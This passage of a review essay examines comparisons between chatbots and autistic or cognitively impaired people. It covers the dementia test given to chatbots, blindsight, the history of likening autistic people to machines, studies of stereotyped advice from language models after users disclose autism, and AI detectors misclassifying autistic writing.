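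Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the causes may differ. Models' false statements probably come partly from inaccurate information learned in training, while receptive aphasia comes from damage to the connections between words and meanings. The errors differ too. A chatbot that invents a journal article usually describes it in a clear sentence, whereas a listener may not be able to tell what someone with Wernicke's aphasia means.

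Their study uses measurements of activity inside both brains and models, but it does not identify a mechanism that causes errors in either. To find one, researchers would have to change something inside a model and see what goes wrong. Wang and Li (2025) do this in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, disrupting selected components to reproduce the error patterns seen in aphasia.

### A dementia test for chatbots

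In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) looked only at chatbots' answers. They gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test that doctors use to check for early signs of dementia. A score of 26 or more generally counts as normal. The BMJ published the paper in its Christmas issue, which is known for real research on light-hearted subjects.

The chatbots did well on naming animals, repeating sentences and finding what two things have in common. They lost points for drawing a clock and for joining numbers and letters in order. Four of the five lost two points because they did not state where they were. Claude, one of the four, replied that the place would depend on where the user was. The researchers describe this as a mechanism common in patients with dementia, but it is a reasonable answer for a chatbot. Adding those two points back changes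 two of the diagnoses.

| Chatbot | Score | Score with the location points added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 26 | 28 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 25 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 27 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 16 | 18 |

A low score worries a doctor because most adults can draw a clock, so a patient who can't has probably lost an ability. These chatbots hadn't lost any ability, because the paper calls versions "older" if they were released earlier, and those versions were worse from the start, as a commenter on Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) noted. Dayan and colleagues joke that the six-point gap between the two Gemini versions may indicate "rapidly progressing dementia", since they were released less than a year apart.

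They also showed the chatbots a picture in which a boy is about to fall while stealing cookies. None expressed concern for him, which the paper links to the loss of empathy in one form of dementia. But the task is to describe the picture. The paper is joking, but an autistic person who describes a scene accurately without mentioning anyone's feelings may be seriously judged to lack empathy.

Dayan and colleagues say they use clinical terms only as metaphors, without implying that machines and people think alike. But they also conclude, apparently seriously, that the results challenge the idea that AI will soon replace doctors. BMJ Group's press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, mentions the Christmas issue without explaining that it is traditionally lighthearted, and Language Log found that several news outlets reported the story as serious. The scores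 fairly record what five chatbots could draw and recall in 2024, but the comparison with dementia comes entirely from a test that doctors designed for people.

### Blindsight and experience

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people unable to see anything in part of their visual field. When asked to guess, some can still locate an object there or judge its movement better than chance, an ability called blindsight. Some can even identify an angry or fearful face that they report not seeing.

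In *The illusion of AI consciousness*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientists Vanessa Hadid, Karim Jerbi and John Krakauer (2026) use blindsight to argue that a chatbot's caring words are no evidence that it feels anything. In 2023, Long predicted that embarrassing failures would soon teach most people not to mistake a chatbot's fluency for intelligence. Three years later, Hadid and colleagues still find that people infer a mind from fluent, emotionally attuned text.

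Their essay uses blindsight as an illustration. It reports no new data and does not claim that models work like a damaged visual system. A single human example is enough to show that useful behaviour can occur without reported experience, but it cannot show that a chatbot lacks experience. Researchers believe that experience is missing in blindsight because the person, who can see in other parts of the visual field and knows what seeing is like, reports not having it. Kim and colleagues changed a chatbot's reports about itself by suppressing one internal signal, so such reports are much less reliable.

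Hadid and colleagues also write that chatbots offer reassurance "without any real comprehension", but their example of blindsight does not support this. A person with blindsight extracts information about an object without experiencing it. If anything, this suggests that a system could comprehend something without feeling anything. Long's essay also conflates comprehension with feeling.

There is also some evidence that models differ from people with blindsight, who act on visual information even though they report seeing nothing. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal signal for a concept into a model. The model sometimes reported an "injected thought" before it had written anything about the concept. In those cases it reported the information, but this does not show that it experienced the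 thought.

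## Calling AI autistic and calling autistic people machines

People who casually call AI autistic usually have in mind a list of traits that chatbots and autistic people supposedly share, rather than results from false-belief tasks or brain scans. According to a typical list, in the technology news site Inside Telecom's article *When AI's Mind Seems Autistic*, both take language literally, fixate on details, depend on fixed routines, miss social cues and remember information well. Writers compared autistic people to machines long before chatbots existed, which helps explain why the list sounds plausible.

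### The list of shared traits

The list works only if each item is true of both current models and autistic people generally. Even then, traits that fit the same description can have different causes.

Literal interpretation is the comparison that fits language models worst. Inside Telecom claims that AI programs "always misfire on sarcasm, context, or subtlety", but GPT-4 did slightly better than people on Strachan and colleagues' irony test. A chatbot that takes a joke literally may do so because it received only the words, without the speaker's tone or expression. Some autistic people find figurative language hard, and their general language ability probably explains part of this, as it does for false-belief scores. Others have little trouble with it. All 44 autistic participants in Mazza and colleagues' study recognised that Ms Rossi's statement about drowning her kittens was untrue.

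A chatbot can seem fixated on details because it gives long answers full of qualifications, which post-training probably encourages. But older models often missed details that mattered. The one Ullman tested answered as if the transparent bag were opaque, as in the familiar version of the story. Many autistic people do concentrate intensely on a few interests, although the diagnosis doesn't require it. Monotropism is one proposed explanation. Nothing comparable seems to happen in a chatbot, which writes as readily about one subject as another.

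The item about routines is misleading because a consistent style is different from a need for sameness. Training makes chatbots likely to reuse stock phrases and layouts, but they can answer the same question differently each time, and a stray space was enough to change one answer in Ullman's experiment. An autism diagnosis doesn't require insistence on sameness, and some autistic people don't have it. For those who do, a routine can prevent frightening changes. A chatbot has no day to plan, and nobody has shown that an unexpected request distresses it.

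Difficulty with social cues has the most evidence behind it, both for autistic people and for language models. It is part of the autism diagnosis, and the models in *OmniToM* often misjudged which characters had access to which information. But an autistic person may miss a glance because she is concentrating on the words, and non-autistic people often misread her too. A model reading a story has only a written description to work from, and its errors often come from losing track of who saw what.

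*Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) cites research that lists memory among the strengths of autistic people at work. It also cites an estimate that 37% of autistic people have ADHD, which often involves forgetfulness, so we can't assume that any particular autistic person has a strong memory. A language model draws on learned patterns of which words are likely to come next, which is why a chatbot can recite a famous poem and also invent a journal article. An autistic person who knows hundreds of bird calls, by contrast, probably learned them because she loves birds.

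### Asking a chatbot about itself

Inside Telecom took its list from a chatbot. A user had asked the chatbot whether it was autistic, and it replied that it had no human brain and did not literally experience autism, but that some of its traits "can resemble what people describe in autism spectrum conditions".

That wording is more careful than the headline, but the answer is still poor evidence. A model learns from what people have written, including decades of text that likens autistic people to computers. When someone asks about the resemblance, the model can reproduce that text without observing anything about itself. Asking about a resemblance also prompts the model to list similarities, and a user who asked for differences would probably get an equally fluent list. Chatbots' descriptions of themselves are also unstable, as their widely varying questionnaire scores in Khadangi and colleagues'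 study showed.

A better source would be a large set of ordinary conversations in which judges counted literal readings or missed hints without knowing why. They would need to do the same for autistic and non-autistic people.

### The autistic person as machine

In 1959, the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim published an article about Joey, a "mechanical boy" who behaved as if machines ran him. Before he ate, Joey plugged himself into an imaginary electricity supply. Bettelheim blamed such children's condition on cold parents. Researchers later abandoned that theory, but the image of the mechanical child persisted.

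Keyes (2020), in *Automating autism*, draws on scholars of rhetoric, including Yergeau, to describe two ways people associate autism with computers. In one, autistic people are naturally gifted with computers. In the other, they *are* computers, robotic and unlike other people. The flattering version easily turns into the other, because explaining an autistic programmer's skill by saying that she thinks like a machine makes both claims. Williams (2021), in *I, Misfit*, adds that diagnostic measures reinforce the association by looking for monotonous speech, jerky movements and over-logical minds. In 2020, a Forbes editorial compared autistic people with self-driving cars.

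The machines in the comparison have changed. Joey's ran on wires and motors, and the computers of later stereotypes followed strict rules and handled everyday language badly. A chatbot is talkative, good with figurative language and sometimes inconsistent. If people had based the comparison on careful observation of machines, they would probably have dropped much of it when the machines changed. Instead, the popular list describes chatbots as if they had the habits of older computers.

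### Keyes on knowledge and personhood

Keyes, who writes as an autistic person, examined how people working on AI describe autism in two very different settings. One was research that uses machine learning to diagnose autism, for example from eye movements, gait or voice recordings. Keyes collected 82 papers by searching for work on autism and machine learning and following the citations between them. The other was Daivergent, a company that hired autistic people to label data for training AI, at $15 to $20 an hour. Keyes collected its website, marketing and press coverage from its founding in December 2017 to December 2019. Keyes reasoned that a description found in both settings would probably be common elsewhere in AI.

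Keyes used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading texts closely to find what they assume, whose voices they include and what readers come to accept as known. Keyes labelled passages about autistic people and grouped them into themes, such as autism as an epidemic or as a financial burden. The paper focuses on whether the texts portray autistic people as able to know things and to communicate what they know.

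Keyes's argument begins with both sets of texts describing autistic people as poor at communicating and at understanding others. On a common theory of empathy, people understand others by drawing on their knowledge of themselves, so someone who supposedly can't understand others must also lack self-knowledge. On this view, nobody needs to consult a person who doesn't know her own mind, so relatives and professionals speak for her and her own choices count for little. And if being a person means being able to know and choose, she is no longer fully a person.

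One diagnostic study used "participants" to mean the parents, though its data covered autistic people up to age 17. Daivergent's founders, who both had autistic relatives, told reporters what autistic people want, while autistic people hardly appeared in the coverage. The company's supporters praised workers who could do repetitive tasks "month after month" and would stay loyal. Keyes notes that this sounds more like praise for a machine than for an employee who might ask for a raise.

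Some of Keyes's other evidence is weaker. A study of toddlers has to rely on parents, because toddlers can't fill in forms. One of the most damaging quotations contrasts "these folks", who stock the pantries, with the "people" who can then focus on work. It comes from a manager at another company, Salesforce, who was talking about employees with intellectual disabilities more generally. Keyes also doesn't report how many of the 82 papers contain each kind of description, so we can't tell how typical the quotations are. Keyes did not follow patients or interview Daivergent's workers, so the predicted consequences for them, such as managers not taking a union seriously, are untested.

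### Why fairness metrics miss the harm

Developers often check an AI system for fairness by comparing its results across groups. For a program that screens children for autism, one common test is:

P(flagged | autistic, girl) = P(flagged | autistic, boy)

This means the program should flag the same proportion of autistic girls as autistic boys. If it flags 80% of the boys and 50% of the girls, it fails, and developers can try to correct it.

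Even if they succeed, the research paper can still describe every one of those children as dangerous and incapable of learning, and an autistic teenager who disputes the result may still find that nobody believes her. Neither problem would change any number in the equation. Keyes calls such harms discursive, meaning they lie in how people talk about a group and what that talk makes acceptable.

Besides using metrics, AI ethics asks developers to explain their decisions and answer to the people they affect. Keyes argues that explanation and accountability work only if developers regard the injured person as a credible source, and that these descriptions take away that credibility. Yergeau made a similar point about the psychiatric ward, where staff treated objections as symptoms. Keyes suggests that people shouldn't have to show independence and rationality to be heard, since everyone depends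 on other people. This is persuasive about who deserves a hearing, but it leaves open what a developer should do when an autistic person and her parents disagree. Keyes acknowledges that no set of principles will settle every such case.

### Robots as teachers

Roboticists have built many robots to teach autistic children social skills. Williams links these robots to the stereotype that autistic people are robotic. It is odd to expect a machine to teach children how to be more human when others consider those children too much like machines.

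Roderick (2023), in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, describes how three metaphors that researchers use for therapy robots also characterize autistic children. Calling the robot a "crutch" implies that the child's social ability is injured. Calling it a "bridge" places the child in a world of objects, cut off from the world of people. Researchers also present the robot as a simplified human, with few expressions to avoid overwhelming the child. Roderick argues that simplifying the robot to suit an autistic child suggests that the child is a simplified human too.

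That last step does not follow automatically. A large-print book suits someone with poor eyesight without implying that the reader is simple. Roderick analysed only texts. To find out whether therapists make this inference, researchers would have to compare how therapists see a child before and after working with a robot. But the metaphors do discourage researchers from asking whether the child already has relationships that they have overlooked. Roderick gives the example of a boy whose enthusiasm for chess and Star Wars counted as a sign of autism, although he shared both with his family.

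Hundt and colleagues, a team of neurodivergent and non-autistic researchers, examined 12 reviews of autism robots published since 2020. They found that most research on these robots aims to change autistic people's behaviour, often by training eye contact, which many autistic people find uncomfortable or painful. When autistic people in Scotland ranked 25 topics for autism research, treatments and interventions came 24th. The team considered designing a robot to cure "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder", whose symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk. They decided against it because non-autistic readers might find it hurtful, and asked other roboticists to show autistic people the same consideration.

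Williams's later book extends the argument from robots to AI in general. Quinn (2026) reviews the book in *Disabling Intelligences* and explains that Williams argues the AI industry has inherited from eugenics the habit of separating worthy from unworthy minds. Ranking programs on a benchmark is very different from deciding which people should have children, so this very broad charge needs evidence about particular systems and what people do with them. Williams's idea of the "Disability Diversion" is easier to test. It occurs when developers justify a technology by its benefits to disabled people without designing it around what those people want. One can check for it by asking who took part in the design and who eventually bought the product.

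### Autism in emotion-recognition research

*Autism and the Making of Emotion AI* (Nagy, 2022) describes three roles that autism played in the history of programs that recognise emotions from faces. It gave developers an appealing purpose, since they could say that the software would help people who have trouble reading faces. It also gave them ideas about how to break emotion down into something a computer could process, and a setting in which to test prototypes.

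Rana el Kaliouby's work is an example of research moving from assistance to business. At Cambridge, she helped develop an "emotional hearing aid" for people with Asperger syndrome, which used a library of acted expressions that Baron-Cohen's group had produced as a teaching aid. She later co-founded Affectiva, whose software measured viewers' reactions to advertisements.

Nagy concludes that disability became a resource for companies that profit from data about people's emotions. A researcher can sincerely want to help autistic people and still produce something that is worth more to advertisers. Nagy's account also complicates the popular claim that AI is autistic, which assumes that autistic people and machines share a difficulty with emotions. These developers used a theory of that difficulty to build machines that were supposed to lack it.

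### What developers mean by "robotic"

For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people in the United States who research, design or build human-like AI what makes it seem human. An autistic researcher led the study. Each participant gave two interviews and completed two surveys.

Participants most often faulted systems for seeming uncanny. One found text-only communication "overly robotic", and another worried that monotonous advice would make a chatbot seem less human. Many autistic people prefer to communicate in text, and people often criticise them for having a flat voice. Rizvi and colleagues therefore argue that developers who remove these traits to make a system more human also imply which people count as fully human. Twelve of the 16 participants had not considered the access needs of neurodivergent users, and 12 did not discuss how their designs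 might influence ideas about normal communication.

The participants were talking about software, though, and the researchers made the connection to autistic people. A developer can dislike a monotonous voice in a navigation app without thinking less of a colleague who speaks that way. The study shows an overlap between the words used to describe software and those used to describe autistic people, but it would take an experiment to show that one affects the other. The study does support saying "this voice is hard to listen to" instead of "this voice isn't human", because the first criticism is more useful and doesn't insult anyone.

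### Experiments on dehumanizing descriptions

Psychologists use "dehumanization" for several ways of denying someone full humanity. *Academic, Activist, or Advocate?* (Botha, 2021) lists traits that people may deny to others, including warmth, depth, rationality and agency. Comparing people to machines usually denies them warmth and feeling, while comparing them to animals denies them reason and self-control.

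In *There's Something Missing in Their Brains*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Vikram Jaswal, Robertson (2024) tested whether such descriptions change children's attitudes. The three preregistered studies had 354 American participants in total. In the first two, participants aged 8 to 10 heard about two autistic children with similar characteristics, each from a different group. Only the descriptions of the groups differed. Participants heard that one group lacked basic human characteristics and acted like animals, and they heard a more humane description of the other.

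The participants rated both groups as less human than non-autistic children, and rated the group with the dehumanizing description lowest. They also said that teachers and other adults should educate and punish the two groups differently. Because each child heard both descriptions, the participants may have guessed what Robertson expected. The third study avoided this by giving different children different stories. Those who heard language from an award-winning children's book about an autistic character rated autistic children as less human than did those who heard a humanizing alternative.

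These studies are good evidence that wording affects how children see their autistic peers, and that even people who aren't hostile can use harmful wording. But Robertson used comparisons with animals, not machines, and calling a chatbot autistic is less direct than telling a child that her classmate acts like an animal. It is unclear whether it has a similar effect. The same design could be used to test this by having participants read about an "autistic" chatbot before they rate autistic people.

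Elderkin and Todd (2026), in *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, measured how far non-autistic people see autistic people as machine-like. They assigned 527 non-autistic students to think of an autistic man, an autistic woman or a non-autistic man or woman. In each of 400 trials, a student saw two blurry versions of the same face and chose the one that looked more like the assigned kind of person. Averaging a student's choices gave a picture of the face that student had in mind. Other students, who didn't know what the pictures represented, then rated them on a scale from 0 (like a calculator) to 100 (fully human). The original students also rated their assigned group directly on the same scale.

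| Group | Direct rating of the group | Rating of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic men | 80.1 | 60.7 |
| Non-autistic men | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Autistic women | 81.0 | 58.6 |
| Non-autistic women | 86.2 | 66.7 |

Raters judged the pictures of autistic people to be nearly eight points more machine-like, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how warmly raters felt towards the faces. The direct ratings showed no overall difference, although autistic women scored somewhat lower than non-autistic women.

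Elderkin and Todd suggest that students may have toned down their direct answers. That is possible, but the two measures may also capture different things, since a student's direct rating did not predict how machine-like other people found the picture (r = −0.03). Those people also rated the pictures of autistic people as more animal-like, by about 14 points. The students therefore seem to have imagined faces that others found strange or unattractive in general, which is worrying but does not show that they associate autistic people specifically with machines.

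People may also fail to notice the effect of a description that isn't about them. In *Autistic and Non-Autistic Undergraduates' Responses to a Textbook Vignette on Autism*, 86 autistic and 86 non-autistic students read a psychology textbook's account of an autistic child. The autistic students found it more offensive and stigmatizing, and less useful, than the non-autistic students did. A writer who thinks a comparison is harmless should ask some autistic readers before publishing it.

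### Kinship with computers

Some autistic people make the comparison themselves. Temple Grandin likens how she searches her memory to a computer program, and Murray and Lesser described computers as well suited to autistic attention. In *Embracing the Robotic*, Hogerhuis (2026) studied stories on AO3, a large fan fiction archive, and found that many writers had reclaimed the robot as a symbol for being both neurodivergent and queer. They knew the stereotype and embraced it critically, as other groups have done with words used against them.

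These writers may still reinforce the stereotype if readers take one person's metaphor as a fact about everyone with the same diagnosis. But a rule against all such comparisons would take away a description that some autistic people find accurate and enjoy. It would also assume that others know better how autistic people should describe themselves, an assumption Keyes and Yergeau object to.

Who makes the comparison matters, but does not decide whether it is demeaning. Grandin compares a specific part of her thinking to a program, without suggesting that she lacks feelings or that her account of herself is unreliable. A non-autistic person could make a similarly specific comparison without contempt, for example by saying that an autistic friend and a search engine both give direct answers. The friend could disagree, and her standing as a person would not depend on who was right.

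The comparison becomes demeaning when someone uses it to conclude that a person has no inner life, need not be consulted or will never tire of dull work. Praise can do this as easily as an insult, as Daivergent's publicity shows. Affectionate comparisons can also be demeaning. An Inside Telecom article describes how the "autistic" chatbot reminded a writer of his father, a rocket scientist who loved routine and struggled with figurative language. The article uses this fond memory of one man to support a claim about a whole group of people.

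Calling a chatbot autistic because it made a mistake is also demeaning, since it turns a diagnosis into a word for a fault. The speaker could instead say that the chatbot took the question too literally, which would be more useful to anyone trying to fix it.

Many people object to machine comparisons by listing the human abilities that autistic people have. NeuroClastic's *The Rampant Dehumanization of Autistic People*, an essay by an autistic writer, warns against relying on this defence. The writer points out that cooking was also important in human evolution, but nobody considers people who can't cook less than human. An autistic person who never speaks, or who fails every test of theory of mind, is as much a person as anyone else, however capable chatbots become.

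## How language models portray autistic people, and autistic writing mistaken for AI text

A language model learns about autistic people from text written mostly by non-autistic people. This can affect how it advises autistic users, judges conversations, and describes autism to other people. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams measured these effects to find out whose social assumptions the models reproduce.

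### Advice after a user mentions autism

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested whether models give different advice to users who disclose that they are autistic. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* that Caleb Wohn, who is autistic, thought back to growing up, when he would have been tempted to confide in something that seemed objective.

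The team took 12 stereotypes about autistic people from earlier research, such as that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance, and turned each into a dilemma with two options. In the introversion dilemma, coworkers invite the user for drinks after a draining day, and the user asks whether to join them or decline. Six models wrote variations to make 120 versions of each dilemma. Each model then answered every version ten times under each of four conditions: the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait, claimed the opposite trait, disclosed autism, or added nothing. This produced about 345,000 answers.

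The first two conditions checked that the dilemmas really involved the stereotypes. Claiming the trait instead of its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Disclosing autism did so in 36. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time after disclosure and 15.5% of the time without it. Wohn and colleagues summarise such changes as:

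gap = |A − N| / max(A, N)

The gap compares how often a model recommends an option when the user discloses autism (A) with how often it does so otherwise (N). For Claude, the gap is 0.79 when counting advice to decline but 0.70 when counting advice to accept, so the percentages are easier to interpret. Across the six models, disclosure made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also became more likely to advise sticking with familiar choices, avoiding confrontation and staying home instead of going on a date. Disclosure made little difference to advice on the dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness and honesty.

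Stereotypes explain only part of this, because disclosing autism did not have the same effect as claiming the stereotypical trait. Across versions, sensitivity to one was only weakly correlated with sensitivity to the other, with average correlations ranging from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. The models may be more cautious with anyone who mentions a diagnosis. Testing this would require a further condition in which the user discloses, say, deafness or depression.

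The percentages also don't show which advice is better. Going home may be good advice for someone who already feels drained, so perhaps the models were too quick to tell everyone else to go out for drinks. Wohn and colleagues showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. A third "really appreciated" the caution because they didn't want a chatbot to push them into burnout. A fourth thought the caution kept people safe but didn't help them be themselves. The paper's title comes from a participant's reaction to one especially cold answer. Even so, only one of the 11 said they would not disclose their autism when asking a chatbot for advice.

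Some participants viewed the advice more favorably after reading the model's explanation. One had expected condescending reasoning but found concern for the autistic person's comfort. But an explanation can sound considerate even if the model gives almost every autistic user the same advice, and an individual user never sees that pattern.

Newer models have replaced all six in this study, which also forced them to choose between two options. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, the chat version of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though these are no longer current either. Some of its 24 requests asked how to force oneself to be more "normal". Two other models rated how strongly each answer encouraged masking, on a scale from 0 to 4. Telling the models that the user was neurodivergent hardly changed the average score, which went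 from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT-5. Adding instructions, including one not to recommend imitating non-autistic behaviour, lowered the average to 0.31 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5, which mostly shows that the models followed instructions. The two raters agreed too little about stereotyping for those scores to be usable, so the study doesn't show whether stereotyping has decreased.

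### Who has to improve

Mentioning autism can also make a model's judgements more even-handed. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker replies directly or literally. In one, the first speaker asks whether the second has checked if any tickets are left, and the second replies, "Yes, I checked." GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and an autistic co-author and two autistic advisers revised them. The model then had to decide who, if anyone, needed to improve their communication. The researchers also tested prompts that identified one speaker as autistic, included an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", or did both. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the direct or literal speaker.

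| What the second speaker does | Nothing added | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an implied request | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Takes a figure of speech literally | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Sounds blunt | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

GPT-4o hardly ever blamed the first speaker, although a clearer question would have prevented the misunderstanding about the tickets. It accepted some literal replies that it took as jokes. When one speaker said that a woman had a sharp tongue, the other asked whether she should be careful not to cut herself. GPT-4o called this witty and found no fault with either speaker. Apparently it objected to literal replies because it took them as misunderstandings, not because of their wording.

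The instruction about neurodiversity almost reveals the answer the researchers hoped for, so the drop to 1% shows that GPT-4o could give a more balanced judgement, but not that it would do so for a user who didn't know what to ask. The direct speaker always spoke second, so the order could explain part of the effect. Haroon and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the same dialogues. One of the blunt replies tells someone who hopes to take up photography that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up, which many autistic people might also find unkind.

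In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 arguments between partners, chose one partner in each to be autistic, and rewrote the argument accordingly. It often blamed the autistic partner for the conflict. In one case, it explained a broken laptop as an impulsive reaction to overwhelming feelings. Asking a model to show how autism would change an argument invites stereotypes, but GPT-4o wasn't asked to put the autistic partner at fault. The paper doesn't count how often each stereotype appeared.

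*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in simulated teamwork. The researchers had GPT-4o mini play four students completing a group assignment. Each student was autistic in 30 of the 120 simulations, so one character's difficult personality could not explain the results. After each conversation, the researchers asked the characters how it had gone. Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of their conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with another non-autistic character.

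On the questions that named a cause, however, non-autistic characters attributed difficulties to their partner's autism in 35% of conversations, while autistic characters attributed difficulties to their partner not being autistic in 76%. Non-autistic characters also said they had treated their partner differently in 77% of conversations, compared with 39% for autistic characters. This may be because GPT-4o mini, in its written answers, portrayed the autistic students as struggling with hints, noise and too many ideas at once, and made their classmates responsible for being patient and clear. It did not portray the classmates as needing similar help.

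Advice to communicate clearly is often sensible, since many autistic people want that. But the model treated only one side's habits as needs, whereas Milton's double empathy problem describes misunderstanding as mutual. Park and colleagues suggest designing chatbots around that idea. For example, when a message causes confusion, a program could ask the sender whether to rephrase it and offer to help the recipient ask a clarifying question. Their simulation never put two autistic students in one group, so it can't show whether the model would portray them as understanding each other. They also tested only one model, now superseded, and ask others to repeat the study with newer ones.

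### A survey of autism myths

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 178 people in Spain, most of them university graduates. The survey contained 18 myths about autism, such as that autistic people have no empathy, and 10 facts. The paper reports an error rate of 36.2% for people and 44.8% for the models, and concludes that models are more likely to spread these myths than people are to believe them. It attributes the gap partly to personal contact, since a fifth of the participants were close to an autistic person, but does not report whether those participants did better than the rest.

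The headline figures are unreliable. In the paper's results for individual statements, people wrongly accepted about 22% of the myths and failed to accept about 28% of the facts. Those two rates can't average to the headline figure of 36.2%. The researchers also counted each person as agreeing or not, but scored the models by percentage of agreement.

Based on the paper's description of its method, the error rate may be the average agreement with all 28 items, true and false. If so, someone who answered everything correctly would have an "error rate" of 36%, because 10 of the items are true. A model that agreed fully with the true items and only 14% with the myths would score 44.8%, despite agreeing with the myths less than the people did. The paper doesn't give the models' answers to individual items, so readers can't rule this out. The models were the versions available in May 2025, and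 newer ones have since replaced them.

*Beyond Keywords*, the study in which four small models took the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, offers better evidence about whose views models reflect. Rizvi and colleagues also had the models classify 2,121 sentences from Reddit by whether they were offensive to autistic people. The models' answers matched the judgements of people biased against autism more closely than those of people who were autistic or accepting of autism. The models often flagged "aspie" as offensive even when autistic people used it for themselves. But they did not flag descriptions of autism as a deficit or an illness, even when given 58 examples that people had marked as anti-autistic. These models were much weaker than the best of their time, so the errors may partly reflect poor reading comprehension.

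Asking a model to write as an autistic person doesn't solve the problem. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, had ten open models rewrite Reddit sentences in an autistic and a non-autistic voice. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording, but the two voices barely differed for most models. For the autistic version, one model often produced only a heading. The paper attributes these results to safety training, but it did not compare the same models before and after that training.

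### What autistic users report

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I use ChatGPT to humanize my words*, analysed 3,984 Reddit, X and Tumblr posts about ChatGPT by people who identified as autistic. Some used it to start tasks they felt unable to begin, or to ask repeated questions without worrying about annoying anyone. Others used it to reword what they wanted to say. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three messages had produced only a vague promise while customers were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note that explained the fault and asked the colleague to take the lead in fixing it. Users also pasted in confusing messages to ask whether the sender was being sarcastic.

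For one person, this help became "the ultimate masking". They could no longer send an email without ChatGPT, and felt that algorithms were talking to people through them. Another stopped using AI because they believed it harmed society and the environment, although they recognised that it could make life easier for autistic people.

The posts show the range of experiences but not how common each one is, and they have no comparison group. Ma and colleagues cite a woman's post about her former husband, who came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient. They attribute the risk to autistic users' inability to tell emotional validation from factual confirmation, but the posts don't establish such an inability. An agreeable chatbot could also reinforce a false belief in a non-autistic person, so this explanation makes the same kind of generalisation that the other studies criticise in models.

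Several users felt a kinship with ChatGPT. One called it "the earnest little autistic brother", and another wrote that it "thinks in a way we do". These remarks are good evidence of how the conversations felt, and the users may have recognised something of themselves in its patience or its literal answers. But people who use ChatGPT to translate their emails need it to follow non-autistic conventions and write differently from how they do.

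### Shared assumptions and the label "autistic"

"Autistic" poorly describes a model that reproduces the majority's assumptions about autistic people. GPT-4o usually faulted the person who spoke literally, and GPT-4o mini portrayed autistic students largely as classmates who needed managing. In these respects, the models' output resembled what a non-autistic person might write after reading a lot about autism but listening to few autistic people.

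The stereotypes about autism in a model's output don't show that it reasons as non-autistic people do. An autistic woman can grow up believing the same stereotypes, and even apply them to herself, without being any less autistic. People's beliefs about autism depend heavily on what they have heard and read, and reveal little about how they reason.

The bias matters whatever causes it. If an employer used a model to assess interview transcripts, an autistic applicant's direct, accurate answer might count against them. This would be a practical example of Keyes's concern that descriptions can cause harm.

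### Autistic writing and AI detectors

Autistic people also report that others mistake their writing for a machine's. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) cite an autistic professor accused of using AI to write emails and an autistic student whose professor made a similar accusation about her work. The researchers tested whether an AI detector, a program that estimates the likelihood that a machine wrote a text, makes this mistake more often with autistic writers.

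The researchers collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They could not confirm who was autistic, so they called the groups "likely-autistic" and "general-Reddit". They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, an early language model.

In the first experiment, the detector flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as length, date and sentence structure, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the likely-autistic posts. Those posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so for the second experiment the researchers kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each one to 300. The detector flagged 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% of the others,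 and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the likely-autistic posts.

Both differences were statistically significant but small, at four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The detector classified more than 98% of the posts by likely autistic people as human-written, so the study gives little support to the idea that autistic people write like machines. But even a low error rate matters if a school checks every essay a student submits, because one false accusation can do serious damage.

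The likely-autistic posts scored about the same as the others, or slightly higher, on perplexity (how unpredictable the wording is) and variation in sentence length. This does not fit the usual explanation for such errors, which is that detectors tend to associate low scores on these measures with AI text. Chambers and Kelley note that clinicians describe autistic language as repetitive but also as unusual and inventive, and that inventiveness may explain why the posts weren't more predictable.

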